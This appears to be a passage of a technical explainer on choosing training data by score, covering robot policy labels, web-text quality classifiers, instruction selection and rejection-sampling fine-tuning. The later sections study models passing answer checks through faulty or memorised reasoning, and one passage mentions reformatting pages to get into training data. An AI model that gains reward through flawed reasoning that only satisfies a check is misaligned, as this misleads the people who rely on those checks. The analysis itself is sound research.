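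On two of the hardest tasks, folding varied laundry and making espresso, the robot completed more than twice as many jobs per hour as an earlier version fine-tuned only on demonstrations, and it failed about half as often. In a separate test, the robot at first often folded a T-shirt incorrectly from a difficult starting position. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, it succeeded 97% of the time.

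The extra practice data contributed to these gains, so they don't measure the effect of conditioning alone. A comparison on the same data measures it more directly. When folding T-shirts and shorts, a policy trained with advantage-weighted regression had a reasonable success rate but completed far fewer jobs per hour than the conditioned policy. Amin and colleagues point out that weighting largely ignores low-scoring data, while conditioning learns from all the data. In the 2026 version of the paper, they add that their threshold and treatment of corrections worked well but may not be the best choices.

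Developers can also strengthen the effect of the label after training, a technique called *guidance*:

π(a|x) ∝ p(a|x) · [p(a|x, positive) / p(a|x)]^γ

Setting γ = 1 gives the ordinary conditioned policy. With γ = 2, an action that the label makes three times as likely has its unconditioned probability multiplied by nine before the probabilities are rescaled. Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, found that performance on offline reinforcement learning tasks rose reliably with more guidance. But Amin and colleagues warn that strong guidance can push a robot's movements to the extremes of their range and make them aggressive. They preferred to adjust the threshold for a positive label.

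Physical Intelligence's next model, described in *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), uses more detailed labels. Each training example includes the length of the attempt, a quality rating from 1 to 5, and whether the robot is making a mistake at that moment. When running the model, developers ask for quality 5, no mistakes, and a length at the 15th percentile for the task. About 15% of recorded attempts were at least that fast, so the developers are requesting a speed that has already been achieved.

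This single model matched the earlier specialist models on their own tasks, partly because its training data included their attempts. Ai and colleagues also trained eight versions on laundry data, using the best 30%, 50%, 80% or 100% of demonstrations, with and without the labels. Adding lower-quality data kept improving the versions trained with labels, but could make those trained without labels worse.

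Such labels help a policy only if they are accurate and the policy responds to them. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *ALIGN*, tested both requirements on two robot tasks, mixing 100 ordinary demonstrations with 100 that contained mistakes and retries. They trained a classifier to choose the labels without first predicting a numerical value, and fed the label into every layer of the network that produces movements. The table shows success rates over 30 attempts per task.

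| Training method | Stacking bowls | Hanging a key |
|---|---|---|
| Clone all demonstrations | 50.0% | 3.3% |
| Labels in the style of Amin and colleagues | 50.0% | 26.7% |
| Best earlier labeling method | 56.7% | 33.3% |
| ALIGN's labels, as text | 70.0% | 40.0% |
| ALIGN's labels, fed into every layer | 90.0% | 56.7% |

The difference between 56.7% and 70.0% is only four attempts, but the full method leads by ten attempts in bowl stacking. Feeding the label into every layer made the label harder for the network to ignore, whereas Decision Transformer seems to ignore impossible requests.

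The labels remain an imperfect proxy. In bowl stacking, with labels in the style of Amin and colleagues, 98.1% of the moments labeled positive were good, but 29% of the good moments were labeled negative. The 98.1% is also weak evidence that the labels identify mistakes, because the test counted only the 20 to 30 video frames after each marked mistake as bad. A method that labeled every moment positive might also have scored well on this measure.

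## Filtering training text and instructions by quality score

Developers can also apply a score before training the first model, to choose the text it will learn from. Language models learn mostly from web pages. Common Crawl, a large public collection of these pages, mixes articles and discussions with menus, advertisements, spam and garbled text, and developers usually discard most of it. They first use simple rules to remove pages that are in the wrong language or have many repeated lines, then use a quality score to choose which of the remaining pages to keep.

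### How a quality classifier works

The usual method has four steps.

1. Choose reference texts that stand for good writing, such as Wikipedia articles.
2. Train a small model, the classifier, to tell these texts from random web pages.
3. Use the classifier to score every page in the collection. The score is its estimate of the probability that the page is a reference text.
4. Keep the fraction q of pages with the highest scores and train the language model on them.

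Nobody checks at any point whether a page is accurate or useful. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, an Apple study first titled *The Data-Quality Illusion*, work out what an ideal classifier of this kind measures:

s(x) = r(x) / (1 + r(x)), where r(x) = p_ref(x) / p_web(x)

Here p_ref(x) is how common a page like x is among the reference texts, and p_web(x) is how common it is on the web. The score favors pages that are common in the reference texts and rare on the web. Suppose science articles make up 10% of the reference texts and 10% of the web, while worked exam answers make up 1% of the reference texts and 0.01% of the web. The ratio r is 1 for the articles and 100 for the exam answers, so the filter ranks exam answers far higher, although the reference texts contain ten times as many science articles.

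### Three filters and what they gained

OpenAI filtered Common Crawl to train GPT-3, which *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) introduced. The filter's reference texts included books, Wikipedia and web pages that Reddit users had linked to. OpenAI drew a random threshold for each page instead of using a fixed cutoff, so it kept a page with score s with probability (2 − s)^(−α). OpenAI set α to 9, which kept every page with a score of 1, about 2.6% of pages with a score of 0.5 and about 0.2% of pages with a score of 0. Filtering and removing duplicates cut 45 terabytes of text to 570 gigabytes. OpenAI also sampled its preferred sources more often, so the Reddit-linked pages were 4% of the final text but 22% of the text sampled during training. OpenAI did not publish a benchmark comparison with unfiltered text.

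*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes FineWeb-Edu, which was filtered using a language model's ratings rather than reference texts. Llama 3 rated 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, with instructions to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge. A much smaller model learned to predict these ratings and scored all 15 trillion tokens of an already cleaned dataset. Keeping the pages rated 3 or higher left 1.3 trillion tokens. The researchers then trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 350 billion tokens from each of the original and filtered datasets. Filtering raised accuracy from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects where guessing gives 25%, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. Developers still use the dataset, for example in *EngGPT2* (2026).

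*DataComp-LM* (2024), or DCLM, compared many filters under identical training conditions. Its main measure, CORE, averages 22 tasks on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Models of about 1 billion parameters scored 27.5 when trained on text cleaned only by simple rules. Ranking pages by how many others link to them lowered the score to 26.1, and asking a language model whether each page was helpful raised it to 28.6. The best filter, a classifier that uses only words and short word sequences, raised it to 30.2.

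Half of that classifier's reference texts came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers that *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes as synthetic. The rest were popular answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. This unusual choice of reference texts made a large difference in models with 7 billion parameters, as shown in the table, where every row keeps the top 10% of pages.

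| Reference texts | CORE | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and simple explanations | 41.0 | 29.2% |
| Mix similar to GPT-3's | 37.5 | 24.4% |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0% |
| Reddit-linked pages | 34.7 | 25.0% |

An existing dataset of the same kind, cleaned without a quality classifier, scored 36.9 on CORE at this size. Its makers extracted the text differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that filtering toward Wikipedia or Reddit-linked pages didn't help.

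### How strong this selection is

When a filter keeps 10% of pages, the filtered text has a KL divergence of 2.3 nats from the unfiltered text, about the same as best-of-26. The next table converts the other keep fractions in the same way. The GPT-3 figures are upper limits because its filter used random thresholds, which let some low-scoring pages through. The size of the looser version of FineWeb-Edu comes from *GneissWeb* (2025).

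| Selection | Share kept | KL divergence (nats) | Best-of-n with the same KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu, rating of at least 2 | 36% | 1.0 | 6 or 7 |
| DCLM's classifier | 10% | 2.3 | 26 |
| FineWeb-Edu, rating of at least 3 | 8.7% | 2.4 | 30 |
| DCLM, all steps from raw web text | 1.6% | 4.1 | 170 |
| GPT-3, all steps from raw web text | 1.3% | 4.4 | 210 |

*The Pile* (2021) tried GPT-3's rule with a similar classifier and kept 6% of pages at the same setting, so the quality score probably accounts for only part of the reduction in GPT-3's training data.

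These numbers overstate how much a filter changes the answer to a given prompt. Best-of-26 applies its 2.3 nats to the answer, whatever the prompt. A filter on training text applies them to whole pages, and much of the effect is on which pages appear at all. Suppose a page opens with x and continues with y. In the filtered text, the frequency of the continuation is

π(y|x) = p(y|x) · P(kept | x, y) / P(kept | x)

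If pages with a certain opening have a 90% chance of passing, the filter makes each continuation at most 1/0.9 = 1.11 times as likely, a divergence of 0.1 nats. If this is typical of the pages that pass, the other 2.2 nats come from changing how often each opening appears. That part of the selection has no effect when a user supplies the opening.

Filtering made education, history and politics much more common in FineWeb-Edu, and business, entertainment and travel rarer. The classifier's input is limited to 512 tokens, and if it reads only the beginning of a long page, filtering cannot change how likely each later continuation is, given everything before it.

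The change is larger for openings whose pages rarely pass the filter. If only 1% of pages with some opening survive, the continuations shift by 4.6 nats. The filter also leaves few examples with that opening to learn from. Compared with models trained on the unfiltered version, models trained on FineWeb-Edu were worse at predicting text from Reddit, Twitter and general web collections, but better at predicting Wikipedia, academic papers and program code.

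### What the scores reward

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt GPT-3's classifier and applied it to 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 US high schools. Schools in wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas got higher scores, but each effect was modest. Doubling local home values was associated with a 1-percentage-point rise in the average score, as was a 17-point increase in the share of adults with college degrees. Together, the school and neighborhood variables explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

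Subject and style had larger effects. Among opinion pieces, articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than articles about food. Doubling an article's length added 9 points, and using "I", "we" or "you" subtracted 5. Under GPT-3's rule, a page with a score of 0.50 passes 2.6% of the time and one with 0.45 passes 1.9% of the time, so a 5-point penalty removes about a quarter of the pages that would otherwise have passed.

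Gururangan and colleagues also compared the scores with other judgments of quality. News articles had about the same distribution of scores whether their source had a good or bad record for accuracy. For essays from an English proficiency exam, the correlation between the score and the examiners' grade was only 0.12. The score depended far more on the essay question, with essays about advertising scoring 67 points higher than those on the comparison topic. Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction. These biases apply to every page of the same kind, so they don't average out over thousands of pages as an independent error would, like the noise in the simple model of regressional Goodhart.

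FineWeb-Edu's ratings come from a much more capable model, but they too depend on style. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. The average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the rewritten versions scored higher in all 26 subject areas. About 6% or 7% of pages (the paper gives both figures) went from rejected to accepted, a large change for a filter that normally accepts only about 8% of its text. Some of the change may be justified, since rewriting can make a badly organized page easier to learn from.

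Part of the problem is the ratings the classifier learned from. Students who applied the same criteria to 100 pages gave scores 0.77 points lower on average than the language model did. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz chose pages whose scores rose most after rewriting, so the gap on ordinary pages may be smaller. They also warn that someone could deliberately reformat web pages to get them into training data. This would be adversarial Goodhart, which cannot arise when the only candidates are an imitator's own samples.

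### When harder filtering lowers accuracy

*An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (Gao, 2021) directly tested whether stricter filtering keeps helping. Leo Gao, who later led the reward-model experiments with best-of-n, used a classifier like the one that filtered GPT-3's training data, with Reddit-linked pages as the reference texts. The six filter settings kept between 59% and 7% of Common Crawl. Each started with enough raw text to leave 40 gigabytes after filtering, so stricter filtering did not reduce the amount of training data. Gao trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on each filtered set and tested it on 13 tasks.

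Average accuracy rose and then fell as the filter became stricter. A few tasks showed no clear trend, but a looser filter worked better than the strictest one on almost all tasks. The strictest setting has a divergence of at most 2.7 nats, so accuracy began to fall at a selection strength that developers commonly use.

Gao attributed the decline to regressional Goodhart, although that alone should not make true quality fall. A second experiment in the 2021 paper suggests a better explanation, which is that the classifier removed useful text because it did not look like the pages Reddit users link to. The share of pages resembling novels stayed nearly constant until the filter discarded about 60% of pages, then fell sharply. The share resembling medical abstracts fell earlier. On tests that use fiction and medical text, accuracy began to fall only after the matching kind of page had become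 rarer.

DCLM found the opposite trend over a similar range. Tightening its best filter from the top 20% to the top 10% (2.3 nats of selection) raised CORE from 38.7 to 41.0. The results are compatible because how much selection helps can depend on the filter's reference texts, and DCLM got its lowest CORE score with the same kind that Gao used.

Nait Saada and colleagues found a different kind of decline when they trained models with 350 million parameters on increasingly selective subsets. Accuracy on easy ARC questions generally kept rising, but the models' predictions of the reference texts improved at first and then got worse. With two of the reference sets, the strictest filters left these predictions worse than no filtering did.

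The ratio r explains this, because as the cutoff rises, the filter excludes every kind of page with a lower ratio, including kinds that are common among the reference texts. In the example above, a strict filter would keep the exam answers and drop the science articles. Nait Saada and colleagues divided one reference set into ten groups by score. Stricter filtering steadily improved the model's predictions on the highest-scoring group but made them much worse on the lowest-scoring group. They conclude that these classifiers work mainly by removing bad text rather than by finding text like the references.

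They also report that a filtered set can be better to train on than the "high-quality" set that guided the filter. Their guiding set was the top 20% of web text as scored by one classifier, and training on it gave 50.1% accuracy. A second classifier used this set as its reference and kept the top 1%, which gave 53.8%. The test doesn't show how much of the gain came from using a second classifier, because the second filter was also far more selective.

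### Whether the benchmarks share the filter's bias

If accuracy on school questions rises while the model gets worse at predicting the reference texts, the gain might come from the filter selecting text that resembles the test. Nait Saada and colleagues got their best accuracy on easy ARC questions by using those questions as the reference texts. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method based on this idea, which scores web text by its similarity to benchmark questions and keeps the top 10% of tokens.

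FineWeb-Edu has a milder version of the same match. Its raters looked for school-level knowledge, and ARC tests school-level science. The researchers also chose the cutoff of 3 because it gave the best balance between performance on knowledge tests and on other tests, so benchmark results influenced the filter's design. A team that tries eight filters and keeps the one with the highest benchmark score is doing best-of-8, with the benchmark as the proxy score.

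In DCLM's comparison of models with 1 billion parameters, the best filter raised CORE by 2.7 points but the average over all 53 tasks by only 0.8. For models with 7 billion parameters, keeping 15% of pages did as well as keeping 10% on the 53 tasks (21.5 and 21.4), though the stricter filter was better on CORE.

Leaked test questions do not explain the gains. When the DCLM team removed text that overlapped with two of the tests and retrained, accuracy on MMLU rose slightly, from 51.8% to 52.7%. Datasets that did well with small models also did well with larger ones, with correlations from 0.84 to 0.98. Filtering helps in other languages too. *From Data to Device* (2026) built an educational classifier for German and found that favoring high-scoring text improved its model, while a model trained on rejected text did worst.

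Filtering seems to make models better at answering questions about academic subjects, at least for a given amount of training. Many users want this ability, but tests of it are weak evidence of whether a model can follow an informal conversation or write a play. For a developer who wants those abilities, the true quality v is different, and the same filter may already be too strict.

### Training without a quality filter

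Small models benefit from filtering partly because they cannot learn everything. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) asked what happens when the model is large and trains for long enough. They took 670 million tokens of raw Common Crawl, made five filtered versions and trained models of many sizes on each, repeating the text when it ran out. They then measured how well the models predicted text from three cleaner collections, including FineWeb-Edu.

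The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did worse when trained on raw text than on almost any filtered version. But at 330 million parameters and above, models trained long enough on raw text did better than models trained on text from any of the five filters. Even adding pages with their words scrambled eventually improved a 330-million-parameter model, apparently because scrambled pages still show which words occur together.

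Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model can learn good and bad text separately, which keeps the bad text from interfering. In the terms used above, a model with enough capacity learns how each kind of page continues, and the prompt determines which kind it writes. This fails when bad text looks exactly like good text. For example, a model that often reads that the capital of France is Copenhagen will learn the wrong capital. When Mohri and colleagues searched for pages related to MMLU questions, they found at least ten times as many pages supporting the right answer as contradicting it, which suggests that false text of this kind is fairly rare for these subjects.

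The small scale favors raw text because DCLM's full set of filters left only 2.1% of the pool, or about 14 million tokens, so training on it meant repeating the same text many times. Mohri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with a looser filter and pools of up to 10 billion tokens. Raw text still did better for large enough models, but only after more training. With a 1-billion-parameter model, it took about one pass through the smallest pool and ten passes through the largest for raw text to come out ahead. Extrapolating to all of Common Crawl, they estimate that raw text would overtake the looser filter at about 10^30 computing operations, around 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs. Until then, they expect filtering to remain important.

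### Labeling bad text instead of removing it

A developer may want a model that can recognize insults but does not write them, and filtering the training text can interfere with this. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that removing toxic text made a model less likely to produce such text but also worse at identifying it. Unexpectedly, a quality filter made the model both worse at identifying toxic text and more likely to produce it.

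Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, kept the bad text and labeled it. They used a classifier to score each sentence for toxicity and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The model learned to predict the marked text, and to generate new text they started its output with the "good" marker. This is the same idea as conditioning a cloned policy on a high return.

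As with return conditioning, labeling and removal would give the same result with unlimited data. In practice, removal leaves the model less text to learn from, and Korbak and colleagues had to repeat what remained to fill the same training budget. They also removed whole documents based on average score, whereas the markers let the model learn from a good sentence in a bad document.

The models had 124 million parameters and were trained on 3.3 billion tokens. Ordinary training gave an average toxicity score of 0.0141, and labeling reduced this to 0.0011. The model trained with labels did about as well as an ordinary one on other tasks. In similar experiments with Python code, filtering reduced violations of a style guide more than labeling did. But labeling was the only method that offered one of the best trade-offs between behavior and general ability in all three tasks, which were avoiding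 toxic text, following the style guide and avoiding personal information.

Labeling from the start also worked much better than adding labels only in the final 1.6 billion tokens of training. Korbak and colleagues conclude that keeping a model from learning undesirable behavior is easier than making it unlearn that behavior later.

The same classifier labeled the training text and graded the model's output for toxicity, so any insult it misses counts as non-toxic both times. Actual toxicity could therefore have fallen by less than the thirteenfold drop in the classifier's score.

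### Choosing examples for instruction tuning

After the first stage of training, developers usually fine-tune a language model on instructions paired with good answers. These collections are small enough for a large model to rate every example, and developers often keep 10% or less, which is again at least 2.3 nats of selection. Each instruction usually has only one answer, so the filter cannot choose between answers to the same instruction. It changes which tasks the model practices and, because the model generalizes, the style of all its answers.

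The method in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) favors examples that, when included in a model's prompt, make other difficult instructions easier for it to answer. Models trained on a selected tenth of the data beat models trained on all of it in nearly every evaluation. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 21.5% higher in head-to-head comparisons when trained on the selected data than when trained on the full data.

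The result alone does not show that the selection score was responsible. If the collection is repetitive, a random tenth might do just as well, so a fair test must include one. *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025) tested random subsets of 1% to 15% of Alpaca, a widely used set of instructions, and they always produced worse models than the full set did. For that collection and model, training on fewer examples did not in itself help. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) compared selected and random sets of 8,192 examples. Models trained on the selected sets predicted the target answers significantly better, but the improvement was small when the target examples came from the same source as the training pool, because a random sample then already has the right mix of tasks.

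Selecting data with different scores also improves different abilities. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* compared two earlier methods: IFD, which measures how much an instruction helps a model predict its answer, and DEITA, which rates the complexity and quality of examples. IFD did better on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges open-ended answers, while DEITA did better on a set of difficult reasoning problems. A developer who tested on only one of these would wrongly conclude that one score was the better measure of quality overall.

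Length bias is a particular risk when a model judges the answers. If both the selection score and the judge favor long answers, choosing long examples will raise the win rate even if the answers are no more useful. AlpacaEval therefore also offers a win rate that corrects for length, which the DCLM team used for its own model. A developer can check a selection score more directly by training another model on the longest tenth of the answers. If that model does as well as the one trained on answers chosen by the score, the score may add little beyond a preference for length.

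Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, reviewed methods that use a few samples of a task to choose training examples for it. They found that published comparisons used very different numbers of examples and often left out the model's performance before fine-tuning, so readers could not tell whether the selected data had helped. In their own tests, no method was best in every setting. Similarity between the chosen examples and the target task consistently predicted performance only when they measured similarity by each example's effect on the model's parameters. Selecting by this measure often worked best on average when they chose few examples, but its advantage shrank as they chose more.

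## Fine-tuning a model on its own best samples

A filter on existing text can only choose among examples that someone has already written. A developer can instead have the model write the examples, keep the ones that score well and train the model on those. These steps make up one round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

1. Choose a set of prompts and draw several answers to each from the current model.
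2. Check the answers. A program can compare a math answer with the known solution or run code against tests, and a reward model can score answers to open-ended prompts.
3. Keep every answer that passes, or the highest-scoring answer to each prompt.
4. Fine-tune the model on the kept answers with the ordinary imitation loss, as if people had written them.

According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, many practical choices remain undocumented, including how developers pick the prompts and the reward model. Reusing the prompts from earlier fine-tuning is the simplest option, but it can cause some overfitting.

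### From STaR to current pipelines

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) used this method to teach GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, to write out its reasoning before answering. They kept the reasoning that led to a right answer. When the model got a question wrong, they showed it the correct answer, had it write reasoning that led there, and added that reasoning to the training data without the hint. After several rounds, the model answered 72.5% of a set of common-sense questions correctly, close to the 73.0% scored by a model 30 times larger that had learned to answer directly.

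Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) use the name rejection-sampling fine-tuning, or RFT, in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*. They drew 100 solutions to each GSM8K training question from a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and added the correct ones to the human-written solutions. Accuracy on new questions rose from 35.9% to 41.7%, and to 49.3% when they pooled solutions from several models.

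In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta selected samples with a reward model instead of an answer check. It generated several answers to each prompt and fine-tuned on the one that scored highest. Only the largest model generated answers, and Meta trained the smaller models on its selected samples. For Llama 3, Meta typically generated 10 to 30 answers per prompt (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024).

Laboratories now often fine-tune a model on its own best samples between two stages of reinforcement learning. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). After the first stage, it collected about 600,000 correct reasoning samples from the trained model and combined them with about 200,000 examples of other kinds, according to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025). *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes the same arrangement, in which the developers used about a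 million checked samples to train the model again from its pretraining checkpoint.

In these pipelines, the model that writes the samples has already been through a first stage of reinforcement learning, so it no longer simply imitates people. If a filter makes an output at most ten times as likely, that limit is relative to the output's probability under this model, which may already be far from how often people produce it.

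### What the trained model converges to

With a pass/fail check, the kept answers to a prompt x are a random sample of the model's passing answers. Given enough data and a flexible enough model, fine-tuning on them produces the imitator conditioned on passing, which is also the result of applying a threshold filter to each prompt separately. If a share q(x) of the model's answers to x pass, the KL divergence of the fine-tuned model from the original on that prompt is −ln q(x), so the model changes most on the prompts it rarely passes. Removing duplicates changes the target. If the developer keeps one example of each solution method, as Yuan and colleagues did, a rare method gets as much weight as a common one.

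Zelikman and colleagues point out that fine-tuning on correct samples approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The approximation gets worse as training continues, because fine-tuning keeps using the old samples while reinforcement learning draws new ones.

If the developer samples n answers to each prompt and fine-tunes the model on the highest-scoring one, the model converges to the best-of-n distribution. Each answer then takes one draw instead of n.

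A fine-tuned model π only approximates the best-of-n distribution π_n, and its errors depend on the training objective. *BOND* shows that fine-tuning on the winners minimizes KL(π_n‖π). This objective heavily penalizes the model for missing answers that best-of-n would return, so the model may spread its probability too widely. Minimizing KL(π‖π_n) instead penalizes answers that best-of-n would rarely return, and can make the model collapse onto a few outputs. BOND minimizes a weighted sum of the two. In a summarization test, equal weights kept both divergences low, and the model's outputs ranked higher than those of a model trained only on winners.

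For the second divergence, the training signal is the logarithm of an answer's percentile rank among the old model's answers, so moving from the 1st percentile to the 2nd counts as much as moving from the 50th to the 100th. Training therefore mostly pushes the model away from bad answers, and the BOND researchers suspect this makes the method harder to exploit.

The BoNBoN method of Gui and colleagues also trains on the worst of the n answers. The best-of-n formula determines how far apart the best and worst should end up. Measured by ln(π/π0), the average gap is

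(n−1) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n−1))

or about 18 nats for n = 8. In a test on dialogues with n = 8, BoNBoN won many more comparisons than other training methods that changed the length of answers as little.

### When a choice becomes a habit

When best-of-n is used at inference time, the scorer checks every answer before the user sees it. After fine-tuning, the user gets an unscored sample, and the model applies whatever the kept answers had in common to new prompts. This lets developers benefit from checks that they could not run during use. For example, they can check answers against known solutions during training, then use the model on questions whose solutions nobody knows.

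The model may also learn a habit that earned high scores only on the training prompts. Suppose most of those prompts ask for explanations and longer answers usually win. When someone asks for a phone number, best-of-n can still return one line if the scorer scores it highest, but a model fine-tuned on the winners may write three paragraphs. The cap of n on the density ratio describes the ideal result on the training prompts and isn't guaranteed to hold on new ones. A developer who finds a fault in the scorer can replace the scorer immediately under best-of-n, but has to retrain a model that has already learned from it.

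### Easy prompts dominate the kept set

If a developer samples the same number of answers to every prompt and keeps all that pass, each prompt's share of the training data is proportional to its pass rate. With 192 samples per prompt, a prompt that the model passes 90% of the time yields about 173 examples, and one that it passes 2% of the time yields about 4. Yet the model's distribution over answers needs to change by only 0.1 nats on the first prompt, compared with 3.9 on the second. In practice, most of the training therefore goes to answers that the model already gives. The imbalance would not matter with unlimited data and capacity, because the model would fit each prompt separately.

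Keeping one winner per prompt, as Meta did, avoids this imbalance, but it keeps a winner even when all n answers are bad. Another option is to cap the number of successful attempts kept per question. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), which trains models to report on the weather, keeps at most two, preferring those with fewer errors, fewer turns and shorter responses. *EmbodiedMind* (2026) keeps questions that the model answers correctly only some of the time, adds a limited share of those it always gets right, and drops those it never gets right.

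A model that produces more correct samples may not learn more from them. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, the 33-billion-parameter model solved training questions 88.7% of the time, but with only 2.78 distinct sets of equations per question. The 7-billion-parameter model was right 53.3% of the time and produced 5.25 distinct sets. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning raised the smaller model's accuracy by nearly 6 points but barely changed the larger model's, which went from 54.6% to 54.5%.

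STaR's hints can supply examples for problems that the model never solves, which a cap cannot do, but the resulting reasoning works backward from a known answer. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the failed attempts of coding agents. A second model judges each step, and training skips the bad steps but keeps them in the context so that the agent can learn to recover from them. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, training only on successful attempts raised the success rate by 2.4%. Including failed attempts in this way raised it by 3.7%, to 32.2%.

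### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A check of the final answer can't distinguish valid solutions from those that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. For example, crossing out the 6s in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, by an invalid method. Both kinds of solution get the same score, so fine-tuning makes them more frequent by the same factor. If 30% of a model's answers are correct, and 30% of those rest on faulty reasoning, these flawed solutions make up 9% of its output before training. They would make up 30% afterwards if training eliminated all wrong answers.

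That 30% is realistic. In *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a language model reviewed solutions from three other models that had reached the correct answer, and found unreliable reasoning in 20% to 40% of them. When the researchers trained a model by reinforcement learning with a final-answer check, its accuracy rose, but the share of its correct answers with faulty reasoning stayed near 30%.

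In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked three mathematicians with PhDs to review solutions by Qwen3-8B that had passed an answer check. The paper groups the problems by how many attempts the model needed before its answers included both a pass and a failure. The table shows the share of passing solutions that each judge rejected.

| Judge | 2 attempts | 3–4 attempts | 5–8 attempts |
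|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians | 28% | 35% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 11.8% | 18.4% | 24.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 6.7% | 9.5% | 12.6% |

The mathematicians read 100 solutions per group, so the difference between 28% and 35% could be chance, but the rise to 49% is probably real. Both language models missed more than half of what the mathematicians rejected. Ding and colleagues found that many other models were too strict and flagged trivial matters such as unsimplified fractions, so estimates from automatic judges can be too high or too low.

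Rao and colleagues explain the rise with a simple formula. If a share α of the model's solutions are sound, and the check passes a share ε of the rest, then

faulty share of passing solutions = (1 − α)ε / (α + (1 − α)ε)

If the filter accepts every sound solution and 5% of unsound ones (ε = 5%), unsound solutions make up about 5% of the accepted samples when half of all solutions are sound, but 71% when only 2% are. Rebalancing the training data toward hard prompts, where fewer solutions are sound, therefore also adds more faulty reasoning.

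Memory may explain some of the lucky answers. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied solutions in which the correct result appears without a derivation. They had the model answer the same problems with no reasoning. The right answer was among its 64 most likely ones for 83% of these problems, compared with 63% of problems where the reasoning had other flaws. Learning to recall answers instead of deriving them won't help a model solve new problems.

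Discarding every faulty solution can also slow early learning. When Ding and colleagues penalized faulty solutions during reinforcement learning, the model improved more slowly at first but eventually did better on competition problems. Shortcuts seem to help a model that cannot yet produce complete solutions.

### A comparison with reinforcement learning

In October 2026, Chaudhry's *Is It RL or Data?* compared one round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method. GRPO samples several answers to a prompt, then makes those scoring above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If all the answers pass or all fail, GRPO learns nothing from them. Chaudhry asked whether GRPO's advantage comes from ignoring such prompts, in which case fine-tuning on the right prompts should do as well.

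Fine-tuning and GRPO were both applied to Qwen3-4B-Base, using the same computer-generated number problems and the same answer check. A typical problem is to take the multiples of 8 in a range, square them, reverse their digits and find the median. The three prompt sets were 100 easy problems, 100 of mixed difficulty, and the 73 of those mixed problems that the base model had solved one to seven times in eight attempts. For fine-tuning, Chaudhry drew 192 answers per prompt from the base model and chose the best of nine training settings for each set. GRPO used a single configuration, without tuning.

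The table gives average accuracy on 300 new problems over three training runs. "Greedy" means always taking the most probable next token, and "sampled" means drawing answers at random.

| Training | Greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 67.3% | 42.5% |
| One round, easy prompts | 65.9% | 53.5% |
| One round, mixed prompts | 69.6% | 54.4% |
| One round, 73 selected prompts | 66.9% | 51.2% |
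| Three rounds, 73 selected prompts | 70.1% | 58.5% |
| GRPO, easy prompts | 74.3% | 70.1% |
| GRPO, mixed prompts | 78.8% | 77.1% |
| GRPO, 73 selected prompts | 77.8% | 76.3% |

One round of fine-tuning barely changed greedy accuracy. Sampled accuracy rose, perhaps mostly because the model learned to finish its answers and state a result clearly. In a control run, GRPO rewarded any finished answer with an explicit result, right or wrong, and sampled accuracy reached 60.3%. The same behavior may also have carried over to GSM8K, where the base model scored 88.0%, the fine-tuned models about 91% to 92%, and the control model 93.2%.

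The bias toward easy prompts was severe. The 34 hard prompts among the 100 in the mixed set supplied only 595 of the 7,961 kept answers, or 7.5%, and five prompts supplied none. On the 100 hardest test problems, the base model scored 29%, the models fine-tuned for one round scored 23% to 30%, and the GRPO models scored 41% to 58%. Restricting fine-tuning to the 73 selected prompts did not help, although Chaudhry had predicted that it would recover most of the gap.

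Three rounds, each sampling from the latest model, closed 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap between one round and GRPO on those 73 prompts, or about 30%. The rest of the gap could come from GRPO learning from failures, drawing new samples at each of its 300 steps, or, in this comparison, using a higher learning rate and more samples. Neither method seems to have taught the model to solve problems that the base model couldn't solve with repeated attempts. With 64 attempts per problem, the base model solved 98 of 100 problems, and none of the trained models did better.

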